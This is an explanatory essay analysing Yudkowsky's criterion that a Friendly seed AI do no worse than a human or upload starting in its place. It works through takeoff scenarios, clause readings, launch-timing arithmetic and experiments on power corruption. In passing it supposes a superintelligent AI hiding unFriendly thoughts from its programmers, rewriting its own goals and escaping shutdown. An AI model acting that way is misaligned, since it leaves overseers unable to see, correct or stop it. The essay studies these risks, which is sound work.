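# Whether a Friendly seed AI can be guaranteed to do no worse than a human start

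## Seed AI, uploads and the meaning of "Friendly"

Friendly AI, with a capital F, means an artificial intelligence whose aims stay beneficial to people however capable it becomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes how programmers might build one and when they should start it. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His standard for starting the system is that the outcome should be at least as good as one that any human or group would have brought about in its place.

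That comparison involves a choice between two kinds of mind that might be the first to pass far beyond human ability. One is an AI designed by engineers, and the other is a person whose mind has been copied onto a computer and enhanced. People already have the mental machinery they use to argue about right and wrong. Most of it is so common that nobody notices it, and Yudkowsky thinks duplicating it in an AI is far harder than settling the moral questions people actually argue about. But he also thinks people have an evolved tendency to abuse power, which an AI would have no evolutionary reason to share. He expected an AI to come first because he thought self-modifying AI was the easiest path past human ability, and he also thought it would be better if an AI came first.

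### The terms

A seed AI is an AI built to repeatedly improve its own design until it far exceeds human intelligence. For example, it might rewrite the part of its own code that searches for improvements. The new version would search better, find a change the old version missed, and make that change too.

If the process runs fast enough, it produces a hard takeoff, in which the system goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within hours or weeks. Programmers could leave it running on a Friday, when it was about as able as a colleague, and return on Monday to find that none of them could follow its work. In a slow takeoff, the same rise would take months or years.

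A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Yudkowsky argues, for example, that a mind able to work out what shape a chain of amino acids will take (the protein folding problem) could design molecular machinery, order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn the DNA into proteins. It would have nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, as soon as the two laboratories filled the order.

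An upload is a particular person's mind, run on a computer by emulating their brain. An upload of a physicist running at a thousand times the original's speed would do a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year. Yudkowsky takes much of his imagery from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which enormous numbers of uploads live inside "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across. He admires the book but complains that everyone in it is still far too human, with an essentially human mental design and no superintelligence anywhere. This matters when comparing uploads with a seed AI, because copying a brain yields a person on different hardware, who would still need a great deal of enhancement to rival the AI.

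"Friendly" describes an AI's behaviour, whatever its internal design. If someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and it kills everyone by converting the whole Solar System into computing hardware, it has followed its instructions but is plainly not Friendly. Yudkowsky's tentative model of Friendliness centres on volition, meaning what individuals want for themselves. Under this model, a Friendly AI does not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, tries to address them where it finds them, and tries to fulfil people's requests. A fully Friendly AI would have to handle any moral question that a human could answer, and an ideal one would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what acting well required.

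He also says programmers may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because both solutions fail once the AI grows.

### Why a single AI with so much power

In Yudkowsky's default scenario, one seed AI becomes superintelligent and reaches advanced technology by the fastest physical route available. As the AI improves itself, it gets better at doing so. It can add hardware, and transistors switch much faster than neurons fire, so the process need not happen on a human timescale. The first such system would therefore have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He treats this potential as unavoidable because it follows from the maximum speed of self-improvement, whatever the AI's goals.

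The step from thought to physical power looks weakest today. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of many proteins since 2020, but the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky had in mind has not followed. Predicting a shape was evidently a smaller part of the engineering than his example suggests. His case does not depend wholly on this example, because he adds that an intelligence beyond the human level would be enormously powerful even without new material technology.

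Yudkowsky distinguishes having such power from ruling people with it. An entity could hold absolute physical power and never use it, so that nobody noticed it existed, or use it only in ways to which nobody objected. He argues that humans are right to stop one another from gathering too much power because evolution gave them the habit of abusing it, and that a mind with no such history needs no such rule. This argument covers only part of the danger. The AI that dismantles the Solar System for the sake of a proof has no desire to dominate, but it does harm because it has a badly chosen goal and the power to pursue it.

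Yudkowsky considers whether many AIs could check one another. He imagines each new AI founding its own polis, so that everybody can live under the definition of Friendliness they prefer. Most of these AIs are good, but sooner or later one is an aggressor and takes over everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. Perfect defences may make the result worse, because nobody could then stop a polis whose rulers torture trillions of captive minds. He compares the arrangement to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. The argument depends on there being no common authority to intervene in such cases, which is why he leaned towards having one.

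### Planning for the worst case

Yudkowsky predicted a single AI, but much of the rest of his scenario comes from an engineering rule, which he explains with a toll bridge. To be conservative, an accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while an engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Friendly AI calls for the engineer's kind of caution, so a design should hold even under assumptions that a cautious forecaster would reject as extreme.

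| Question | Comfortable assumption | Assumption to design for |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is the takeoff? | Months or years | Hours or weeks |
| Who makes the improvements? | The AI needs human help or real-world operations | The AI redesigns itself, quickly and alone |
| How much power does it have? | It must cooperate with people to survive | It has nanotechnology of its own |
| Can programmers see its thinking? | Yes, well enough to know that it is Friendly | No, and it could probably hide unFriendly thoughts |
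| Can it rewrite its own goals? | Not fully | Yes, in any way it likes |
| What if the first version goes wrong? | Someone pulls the plug | A single unrecoverable error is too many |
| Do the programmers understand the problem? | Completely | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

Part of the reason is the size of the stakes. An AI that controls traffic could endanger a few million drivers and pedestrians, while a superintelligent one could endanger everyone. Yudkowsky notes that, by simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the superintelligent case should count as much as certainty of the traffic case, because a thousandth of the roughly six billion people then alive is about six million. He declines to apply such arithmetic strictly and concludes only that people should consider stakes as well as probabilities when deciding what to prepare for. He also concedes that an engineer can add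 harsh assumptions until no design could meet them. If the system that first takes off is stupid enough, he doubts that any training could instill anything lasting in it.

Two rows of the table seem to contradict each other, since programmers who are bound to make basic errors can hardly promise to make no fatal ones. Yudkowsky answers that errors should be made recoverable. He separates Friendship content (getting a particular decision right) from acquisition (being able to learn what is right) and structure (wanting to learn it). A mistake in content, such as a wrong belief about when a patient may refuse treatment, is a small risk in an AI that wants to find its mistakes and can, but a mistake in structure leaves an AI with no reason to look for them. Since he thinks programmer error is nearly certain, he says that even a theoretical case for Friendly AI must first show that the architecture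 can tolerate such errors. This is hard to show because the same architecture must survive every time the AI redesigns itself.

He considers a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would limit its own growth while programmers checked and corrected it. The AI would understand that it could not simulate their guidance well enough to do without them. But he suspects that an AI able to work out for itself why it should wait would usually be sound enough to grow safely at any speed. A controlled ascent would help mainly with an AI that understood the request but not yet the whole reason for it.

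Today's systems do not fit this scheme neatly. Yudkowsky wrote for programmers who would design a goal system and explain it to the AI. Engineers in 2026 train large neural networks on data, much of it human writing, and study the results. In 2001 he listed "self-opaque neural nets" among the less worrying designs, because an AI that cannot read its own goals has trouble rewriting them or resisting its programmers. But the programmers cannot simply read the network's goals either. Human writing is also full of people abusing power, so a trained model could learn that habit from its data in a way that a mind designed from scratch could not.

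### The Transition Guide

Yudkowsky calls the hoped-for result of a Friendly seed AI the Transition Guide. It would safely develop nanotechnology and whatever lies beyond it, work out what should come next, and guide humanity through the transition to life afterward. He compares it to an emissary humanity sends into an absolute unknown. Nobody can write its full instructions in advance, so it must be able to settle questions its makers never considered, including the philosophical question of what Friendliness is.

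The Guide would first decide how large a role to take. It might race to gain as much power as it could, or it might conclude that it should never take such power. Yudkowsky favoured the race, but only if humans alone are corruptible by power, and he wanted the AI to be able to judge for itself whether this was true.

He guesses that the Guide would create the Sysop Scenario, in which a superintelligence acts something like an operating system for all the matter in human space. Harming a person without consent becomes as impossible as breaking a law of physics. Everyone alive is offered uploading and an equal share of the Solar System, or may stay on Earth as they are. People who stay keep their rights, and the Sysop watches unobtrusively so that nobody builds a private hell at home.

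Yudkowsky insists that programmers do not get to choose this outcome. The Sysop is a means, desirable only if it leads to better results than the alternatives, and a Friendly AI should drop the idea if it would not. This makes a mistake at the start more serious. The Guide's makers would hand over both the decision about the future and the power to carry it out, and on the worst-case assumptions they could not take either back. An enhanced human in the same position would hold the same powers, and nobody could take them back then either.

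### AI research by AI in late 2026

Self-improvement has begun, in a slower and more human-assisted form than the 2001 default. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It said "We are not there yet" about an AI that could design its own successor unaided. The fullest outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the nonprofit evaluator studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's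 *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but called that share uncertain. It also judged that AI could not yet contribute highly significant work on its own to the most important stages of training. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A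 day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. A doubled yearly pace is still very far from a rise to superintelligence within weeks, but Mowshowitz thinks, on what he calls a naive extrapolation, that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. Any warning may also be hard to read, because the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

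## What the criterion says and how it can be read

A Friendly AI would begin with its programmers' moral ideas and keep revising them, using its current standards to look for mistakes in the rest. Yudkowsky hoped these revisions would converge on a single answer, regardless of who had written the first version. Because he could not count on this, he set three requirements for an answer to be convergent enough, one of which includes the comparison with humans.

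Definitional feasibility requires the AI's answer to be at least as settled as ordinary intuitions. He guessed that at least 95% of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, so the AI's answer has to rule that out at least as firmly. This is enough to separate Friendly AIs from what he calls "cat-valuing AIs". Normative political feasibility concerns what each person stands to gain or lose from anything the answer leaves open. Navigational feasibility concerns how the AI compares with its alternatives, and has three clauses.

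### The clauses of navigational feasibility

The quality clause requires the AI's solution to match or beat "any solution that would be developed by any living human", and anything an uploaded human would come up with after improving themselves to superintelligence. The upload is much harder to match, because it could spend far longer on moral philosophy than any living person.

Under the risk clause, the AI should be less likely to fail to be Friendly than an upload is to fail morally. An upload could fail because the original was a bad person, or because a decent person damaged their own mind while enhancing it. Yudkowsky does not specify which upload he means. Someone chosen for their good character would presumably be safer than someone chosen at random, so the clause is harder to satisfy if the programmers could have picked the person carefully.

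The fallback clause covers an AI that is not "knowably and blatantly that Friendly". Its programmers may launch it if they estimate that using an upload instead, or waiting for a better AI, would avoid only a small risk relative to the danger the change of plan would add. That danger could come from sources such as military nanotechnology, biological warfare or an unFriendly AI.

An AI could be as good as any upload and still fall under the fallback clause, because the clause applies whenever nobody can tell whether the AI is that good. In practice, it might be the only clause programmers can ever use.

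Yudkowsky did not think the criterion could cover primitive systems. When a system has no real understanding, he wrote, "nothing can possibly be guaranteed, even in the limited sense of navigational feasibility". His example is Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb. Nobody had built anything like it, and when Lenat switched it on, his only safeguard was that a hard takeoff was impossible. Had one happened, nothing in the design would have influenced the outcome, which could have matched a human start only by luck.

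### Solutions, outcomes and understanding

The criterion requires an equally good "solution", an awkward word that in context means an answer to the question of what Friendliness is. An AI could have an excellent answer and still bring about a worse world than a person would have, for example by misjudging how people would react to an offer to upload them. The risk clause covers only those mistakes bad enough to count as failures.

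A year later, Yudkowsky put the standard in terms of what actually happens. Eugen Leitl, a critic on the Extropians mailing list (a forum for transhumanists), had asked him how an AI's ethics would change over the long run. In *Re*, Yudkowsky (2002) answered that he did not know, and that his responsibility was to make sure that "things develop as well from a Friendly AI" as they would from any person or group. This is the clearest short statement of the criterion, and it adds groups, which the original clauses leave out.

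In *Re*, a reply to another critic, Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2003) sets a different standard, which is that the AI must understand moral failure and moral improvement "as well as we do ourselves". Hibbard had objected that only a superintelligence could apply the 2001 definition of Friendliness, and that nobody had rigorously defined terms such as "valid" and "mistaken". Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was "confessedly incomplete" and said he was working on it. Understanding morality as well as people do is a much easier standard than producing results as good as theirs, since people who understand morality well often act badly.

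*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the Singularity Institute's short introduction for newcomers, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The introduction contains no comparison with a human start. An AI could easily meet its definition and still fail the criterion if it did much good but an upload would have done more.

### Which rivals the AI has to match

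Yudkowsky had already extended the comparison to groups in the Q&A at the end of the 2001 text. One question asks whether it would be safer for an uploaded human, or a community of them, to become the first superintelligence. He replies that the AI should ideally be "blatantly more trustworthy" than any person or community, and that even someone with a working uploading machine should still want the AI to go first. He suggests that one way to verify this would be a "wisdom tournament", in which the AI has to make sound moral decisions while partly disabled or misinformed.

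The closing passage of the main text is stricter still, requiring that there be no alternative strategy and "no other configuration of mindstuff, that would do a better job". The AI would then have to do at least as well as every other kind of mind, including every other AI design. If engineers could always build a slightly better AI next year, no AI would qualify. Yet in the next paragraph he gives the design requirement as handling any problem "as well and as altruistically as a human", which an AI might satisfy by being about as good as an ordinary decent person.

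The same passage shows how limited the guarantee is. He wants an AI that can build a happier future "if anyone or anything can", which guarantees nothing in a world where nobody could succeed. If some weapon were so easy to make that every civilisation destroyed itself soon after discovering it, a Friendly AI would lose everything and still have done no worse than a human start.

### Four readings

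These wordings support at least four tests. To tell them apart, let *H* be the comparison class, meaning all the people and groups whose starts the AI has to match. A state *s* is a full description of whatever is unknown at launch and affects the result, such as how quickly a rival project will finish. *V(h, s)* is how good the outcome would be if person or group *h* took the lead in state *s*, and *V(AI, s)* is how good it would be if the AI did. The expected value *E[V]* is the average of *V* over all states, weighted by their probabilities. These definitions assume that one scale of value can measure every outcome, which is open to dispute.

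| Reading | The AI passes if | Closest wording in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human | *E[V(AI)]* is higher than the median of *E[V(h)]* across *H* | As well and as altruistically as "a human" |
| Expected value | *E[V(AI)]* ≥ *E[V(h)]* for every *h* in *H* | Wanting the AI to go first, with an uploading machine at hand |
| State by state | *V(AI, s)* ≥ *V(h, s)* for every *h* in *H* and every state *s* | As good as any solution of "any living human" |
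| Lower risk | The probability that *V(AI)* falls below a failure line *f* is lower than the same probability for every *h* in *H* | A risk of failure below an upload's |

The state-by-state reading follows from taking the quality clause literally and trying to guarantee it, although it looks extreme. The clause requires the AI to do at least as well as anyone would have done in the one state that is real. The programmers do not know which state that is, so to be certain of the result, they need it to hold in every state they cannot rule out.

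This reading is also the strongest of the four. If the AI never does worse than a given person, its average outcome cannot be lower than theirs, so it passes on expected value. Its risk of failure cannot be higher either, because it fails only in states where everyone else fails too. An AI can pass either the expected-value or the lower-risk reading while failing the other.

Suppose there are two equally likely states. In one, the main danger comes from hostile rivals, and whoever leads has to act fast. In the other, the main danger is the leader's own mistakes, and acting slowly is better.

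| | Hostile rivals | Leader's mistakes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A (bold) | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Human B (careful) | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| AI | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The AI has the higher expected value, 70 against 60, and beats the typical human by the same amount. If anything below 50 counts as failure, it also has the lower risk, because each human fails half the time and the AI never does. But the AI falls short when compared state by state, because in either state one of the two humans would have done better by 30 points.

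To pass the state-by-state test here, the AI would have to score 100 in both states, although neither human can expect more than 60. The test compares the AI with A in one state and B in the other, a combination nobody could have chosen in advance. Learning the state before choosing a leader would raise the expected score by 40 points.

The composite gets harder to match as the comparison class grows. Suppose success depends on picking the right one of a thousand options, with no evidence about which it is. Among billions of people, at least one would pick each option, so in every state some living human would have succeeded. But no individual human or AI has more than a one in a thousand chance. No mind, however intelligent or well-meaning, could pass the state-by-state test here, because the information it would need does not exist when it chooses.

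Allowing groups can also change which option has the higher expected value. If A and B form a community, find out which state they are in and let the right person lead, they score 100 in either state, well above the AI's 70. If they cannot find out and toss a coin instead, their expected score is 60, which is below the AI's. Because Yudkowsky included communities in the comparison, the result depends on how much a group can learn and whether its members would defer to the one who was right.

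One way to soften the state-by-state test is to allow a margin, so that the AI passes if it never falls short by more than a fixed amount. In the example, the AI would need a margin of at least 30 points to pass. Another way is to let the AI fall short in a few unlikely states, but that does not help here because it falls short in both states.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky later wanted a different guarantee, that a Friendly AI could change itself a billion times in a row and still keep the internal criterion by which it searches for actions. This guarantee doesn't cover the consequences of those actions, which all four readings compare. An AI could preserve its criterion perfectly and still do worse than a person if the criterion was slightly wrong to begin with or the AI was mistaken about the facts.

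### Why a lower risk can be a worse bet

Lower risk does not imply higher expected value, so the risk clause is not the practical core of the criterion, even though people can at least argue about probabilities of disaster. Suppose an upload has a 10% chance of failing, which is worth 0, and otherwise produces an outcome worth 100. Its expected value is 90. An AI has only a 2% chance of failing, but its successes are worth 60 because it is so cautious that it refuses most of what people ask of it. The AI is one-fifth as likely to fail, but its expected value is 58.8, about a third lower than the upload's.

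Conversely, an AI that fails 15% of the time and otherwise produces an outcome worth 200 has an expected value of 170, which is well above the upload's, but it doesn't satisfy the risk clause.

One kind of failure may be worse than the other even if the successes are equally good. Yudkowsky regarded an unFriendly superintelligence as a total loss for humanity, probably even if its makers kept it in a basement without internet access. A failed upload might be a despot who kept people alive in a diminished world. Suppose success is worth 100 in both cases, a total loss is worth 0, and the despot's world is worth perhaps 30. If the upload fails 10% of the time and the AI 8% of the time, the upload's expected value is 93 and the AI's is 92, so the AI is slightly worse despite failing less often. If the despot were a sadist and the outcome worth −100, the upload's expected value would drop to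 80, well below the AI's.

The quality and risk clauses make more sense when read together. Suppose the quality clause means that the AI's successes are at least as good as an upload's, and the risk clause means that the AI succeeds more often. Then the AI's expected value is higher, provided that its failures are no worse than the upload's. This is probably the most sensible way to read the first two clauses, and it gives a standard that some AI could conceivably meet. But the extra assumption about failures is not safe, given what Yudkowsky thought an unFriendly AI would do.

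### The arithmetic of waiting

The fallback clause requires programmers to compare the risk of launching the AI with the risk of doing something else, but it does not require the AI to be as good as a human start.

Take the case where the alternative is to wait a year for a better version of the same AI. Let *r₀* be the risk that today's AI fails, *r₁* the risk that next year's fails, and *b* the chance that some other disaster strikes during the year. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − *r₀*. Waiting succeeds only if the world survives the year and the later AI then works, which has probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *r₁*). Waiting is therefore better when

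*b* < (*r₀* − *r₁*) / (1 − *r₁*).

Suppose a year's work would cut the AI's risk from 10% to 8%. The formula gives a break-even risk from other dangers of 2/92, or about 2.2%. If other dangers add 0.5% a year, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 91.5%, so the programmers should wait. At 5% a year, waiting lowers it to 87.4%, so they should launch now.

The gains from further work will usually shrink, so delay is worthwhile only for a limited time, even in a fairly safe world. The next table extends the example with made-up figures for the AI's risk in later years.

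| Years waited | Risk that the AI fails | Chance of a good outcome (other dangers 0.5% a year) | Chance of a good outcome (other dangers 5% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 8% | 91.5% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 7% | 92.1% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 92.1% | 80.2% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 91.8% | 76.3% |

In the safer world, the programmers should launch after two or three years. In the more dangerous one, they should have launched at once.

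Yudkowsky's actual wording is stricter than this arithmetic. He lets programmers launch only when the benefit of waiting is small relative to other dangers, not as soon as those dangers outweigh it. In the example, waiting avoids 2 points of risk and adds 5, and few people would call two fifths "small". If small means a tenth or less, other dangers would have to add 20% a year before anyone could launch. If they added between 2.2% and 20%, programmers who followed his wording would wait even though, by their own estimates, waiting was more dangerous. This might still be a good rule, because people who have spent years building an AI are likely to underestimate how dangerous it is.

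The same calculation applies to an upload. Suppose the AI has a 10% risk of failing today, and an upload with a 7% risk will be ready in three years. If other dangers add 1% a year, waiting for the upload gives a 90.2% chance of success, slightly better than the AI's 90%. If they add 2% a year, waiting gives 87.5%, and the programmers should use the AI. But the risk clause forbids this, because they would be launching an AI they believed was more likely to fail than an upload.

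The fallback also sets no limit on the risk. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of failing, and another year's work would reduce that to 39%. The programmers should wait only if other dangers add less than about 1.6% a year. If those dangers add 5%, the programmers should launch the AI despite its 40% chance of failing. The stricter wording also allows them to launch it if the outside danger is high enough.

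Yudkowsky accepted this kind of conclusion, writing that nothing is perfectly safe and that the question is how to minimise risk. He worried that people who find every threat to humanity equally unacceptable will choose badly between them. They might prefer a plan with a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk, and a supposed 5% chance of escaping danger entirely, over a plan with a definite 20% risk, even though the first plan's total risk is 85.5%. He may well be right about the choice, but even the best available plan is not a guarantee if it carries a 20% chance of catastrophe.

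He also describes a point he calls "absolute supersaturation", where there is no reason to wait because nothing the programmers could do would significantly improve the odds and no feasible test would be likely to reveal a remaining catastrophic error. In the formula, *r₀* and *r₁* are then equal, so any outside danger favours launching. But another year's work would also change nothing for programmers who had run out of ideas without solving the problem, and their AI would not be safe.

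The clause counts only catastrophes. It gives no weight to the people who would die of ordinary causes during a delay, whom a Friendly superintelligence might have saved. Counting them would favour an earlier launch. Giving weight to all the generations who might live later would favour a later one, because even a small reduction in the risk of losing them could then justify many years of waiting.

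### Estimating the cost of delay

Yudkowsky expected delay to be dangerous, mainly because of growing computing power. As computers improve, building an AI takes less insight, until any good programmer might manage it or someone might do it by accident. But making the AI Friendly takes as much insight as before. The Institute's introduction concludes from the same argument that it is "unwise to hold off too long" on creating Friendly AI.

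This is a good argument against postponing research on Friendliness, but a weaker one against postponing a launch while that research continues. In the example above, the risk fell from 10% to 8% because people spent the year working on it, and faster computers need not have helped them at all. Faster computers do increase the risk of waiting, because they make it more likely that somebody else launches an unFriendly AI first. For this reason he thought a leading project could reasonably hold its AI back only for a time that was short compared with the usual gaps between projects.

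A team's best choice depends on whether it expects those other projects to wait as well. Suppose that 4 of the 5 percentage points of yearly danger come from rival AI projects. A team that waits alone faces the full 5% and should launch. If every project waits, the danger drops to 1% and waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 91.1%, so all of them should wait. Teams that distrust one another could therefore all launch early even though they would all prefer a joint delay.

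Yudkowsky did not believe a joint delay was possible. He told Leitl that attempts to slow things down would hold back nonprofit and university research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states. He thought the only long-run outcomes were extinction and a successful transition to minds beyond the human level. If so, a pause could not provide permanent safety, and outside dangers would keep adding up until somebody started that transition. This does not rule out a pause of a few years, which is the most that the arithmetic supported.

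Leitl wanted a small group of uploads to go first. As Yudkowsky recounts it, they would hold off enhancing themselves, scan a few million people and spread the copies around the Solar System before lifting all restraints. Yudkowsky thought it absurd that a world with enough computing power for millions of uploads would not already contain an AI. If he was right, an upload was never a realistic alternative when an AI was ready to launch, and the relevant comparison was between launching that AI and launching a later one.

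Some of the dangers he listed have turned out to be less urgent than he feared. Military nanotechnology has not arrived, and no planetary catastrophe has happened in the twenty-five years since he wrote. The chance of surviving those years would have been about 28% at a constant risk of 5% a year and about 88% at 0.5%, so our survival favours the lower figure by roughly three to one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be around to do the calculation if the world had ended. We can also infer little from it about the danger from rival AI projects, which was close to zero for most of that time and is much greater when several companies are near the frontier.

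The estimate of the AI's own risk is even less reliable. In 2002, Yudkowsky told Leitl that, at the computing power then available, anyone clever enough to build a seed AI would not get it wrong by default. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that an unFriendly AI is the default result of a rapid takeoff, because he expects researchers with shallow insights to build it. The two statements are about different kinds of builder, so they do not strictly conflict, but they would lead to very different plans. In another retrospective essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he admits that even after he began taking Friendly AI into account, he did not emotionally believe that failure was possible.

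An error of this kind makes programmers launch too early. Suppose they believe that a year's work would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, when it would cut it from 50% to 40%. They think waiting is worthwhile only if other dangers add less than 2.2% a year, but the true threshold is almost 17%. If those dangers add 5%, they will launch with a 50% chance of success when waiting would have given them 57%.

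## How well a human or a group could be expected to do

To compare the AI with a human start, programmers have to estimate both the AI's own risk and how well people would do in its place. The second estimate depends on which people they have in mind.

### Who belongs to the comparison class

A Friendly seed AI would easily match a random adult with no enhancement, because that person would lack the intelligence to use their lead and a rival AI project could soon overtake them. An upload of the same adult, enhanced to superintelligence, would have all the powers of the Transition Guide, and their character would matter far more than it does in an ordinary life.

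The realistic alternative to launching the AI is the best person the programmers can identify, who may be much less fit to lead than the best person alive. Yudkowsky assumes that human abilities follow a bell curve. If fitness to lead did too, the best of eight billion people would be a little over six standard deviations above average, while only about one person in forty is more than two above. But selectors have only interviews, tests and past conduct to go on. If these correlate with real fitness at 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, the person who looks best will on average be only about 1.9 standard deviations above average in real fitness. If the job attracts people who want power and know how to look trustworthy, the correlation could be zero or negative.

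A committee can pool its members' knowledge and stop one of them from doing something foolish, though it acts more slowly than one person. A state can also use police and courts to hold back rival projects, which can give it time that no private group could get. But its leaders rose by competing for power, and even good ones answer mainly to their own citizens.

A community of uploads might consist of a thousand different people or a thousand copies of one. Different people can catch one another's mistakes, but copies share all the blind spots of the original, so for this purpose they are closer to one person with a lot of time.

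### When the human start is also an AI

Any of these people or groups might decide that building a Friendly AI was the best use of the lead. The comparison class would then include the same AI that the programmers are trying to judge.

If the group would launch the same AI, the two do equally well, and the AI passes the test however bad it is. If the group would spend five years building a better AI, today's AI has to match that one, which may have to match its own successor. A group could also keep control but take all its advice from the AI, in which case its results would mostly depend on how good the AI is.

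Either verdict can be correct if the group uses the criterion to decide whether to launch the AI. Suppose the AI would produce an outcome worth 40, the group's own plan is worth 60, and the group will launch the AI if and only if it passes. If the AI fails, the group follows its own plan and gets 60, so the AI is worse than the group and the verdict is correct. If the AI passes, the group launches it and gets 40, so the AI matches the group and the verdict is again correct. A group that relies on the criterion can therefore make a bad AI pass by launching it.

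Several restrictions on the human start would avoid some of this.

| Restriction | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | The group launching this AI or a better one | Rules out what a sensible group might well do, so the AI may pass against a weak rival |
| Any AI except this one | Ties and circular verdicts | The AI still has to match every design that people might build later |
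| Only technology that exists on launch day | Comparisons with far better future AIs | Rules out uploads for now, and much of the benefit of patience |
| A fixed plan, written before the test | Circular verdicts | The group cannot change course when it learns something |
| Only unaided people | Disputes about whether an enhanced mind is still human | Drops the uploads that Yudkowsky explicitly included |

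The most workable choice is probably to bar AI from the human start and compare today's AI with later ones separately. The fallback clause already separates the two comparisons. A weak human baseline is less of a problem if programmers must also ask whether to wait. But the fallback clause covers only risks, so it leaves out the advantage of a later AI that would be equally safe and much wiser. Someone would also have to decide how much an upload may rewrite their own mind before they count as an AI.

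### The case that people are a poor baseline

Yudkowsky thinks evolution gave people both a tendency to abuse power and a talent for rationalisation, so a person who abuses power may sincerely believe they are doing good.

An upload might also botch their own enhancement. Nobody has tried this, so the size of the risk is guesswork, but small risks would add up. If each change to a mind has a 1% chance of quietly damaging its values, the chance of damage after fifty changes is about 40%. The person might not notice, because they would be checking each change with the mind they had just altered. The risks would add up in the same way for a seed AI that rewrites itself, so this is a reason to prefer the AI only if it can check its changes better. Yudkowsky points out that an AI can read its own code, while people cannot replay a train of thought in slow motion. But an upload could do that, at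 least in principle, and could also keep an unaltered copy of themselves to approve the changes.

Corruption by power is easier to study. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students control over other students' money. For the first experiment, they recruited 478 people from business classes at a Swiss university and picked 162 at random as leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and chose once among three or four ways of dividing the money. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more, which cost the follower 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 more than the default and cost the follower 180. Both selfish options reduced the group's total.

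The probability that a leader made a selfish choice doubled between the least and most powerful conditions.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers announced this result before play began. The 168 leaders then each made fifteen decisions, in three stages of five. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, gained two more followers in the second stage and a very selfish fourth option in the third.

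Most leaders broke the standard they had just endorsed. Among those who had rejected the selfish option in the poll, 44 of the 94 with low power (47%) never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 13 of the 67 with high power (19%). High-power leaders also became more selfish over time. Their estimated probability of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39%, while for low-power leaders it stayed between 13% and 15%.

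Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty started out less selfish, but they were no better protected against the effect of extra power. This suggests that testing candidates beforehand may not be a reliable way to find a trustworthy upload.

The evidence for testosterone's role is weaker. Bendahan and colleagues found that power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone in their saliva. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* reports no link between testosterone and sharing in a similar game among a large group of young adults, although it measured the hormone in hair. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes another experiment, in which half of 206 people were told they would be "boss" of a group task. It attributes power's corrupting effect to growing narcissism.

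The Swiss design may also exaggerate the effect of power. In the second experiment, when a leader with one follower took 50 extra points, the follower's pay fell from 70 to 10. When a leader with three followers took the same amount, each follower's pay fell only to 50, so leaders may have found it easier because nobody lost very much. Leaders with the fourth option also had two selfish choices instead of one, and could gain much more. But people did badly in this game even without the extra power. Among the low-power leaders, who controlled one person and modest sums, 53% broke their own standard at least once.

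Whether someone with absolute power would behave in the same way depends on what they want. Bendahan and colleagues model a leader's satisfaction as

*U(x)* = *L* + *l*·*x* − *c(p)* · max(*x* − *n*, 0).

Here *x* is how much the leader takes, *L* is the money they start with, *l* is what they gain from each unit taken, and *n* is the most that other people consider acceptable. The discomfort of taking each further unit is *c(p)*, which the researchers expect to fall as power *p* rises. A leader takes more than *n* when *l* is greater than *c(p)*.

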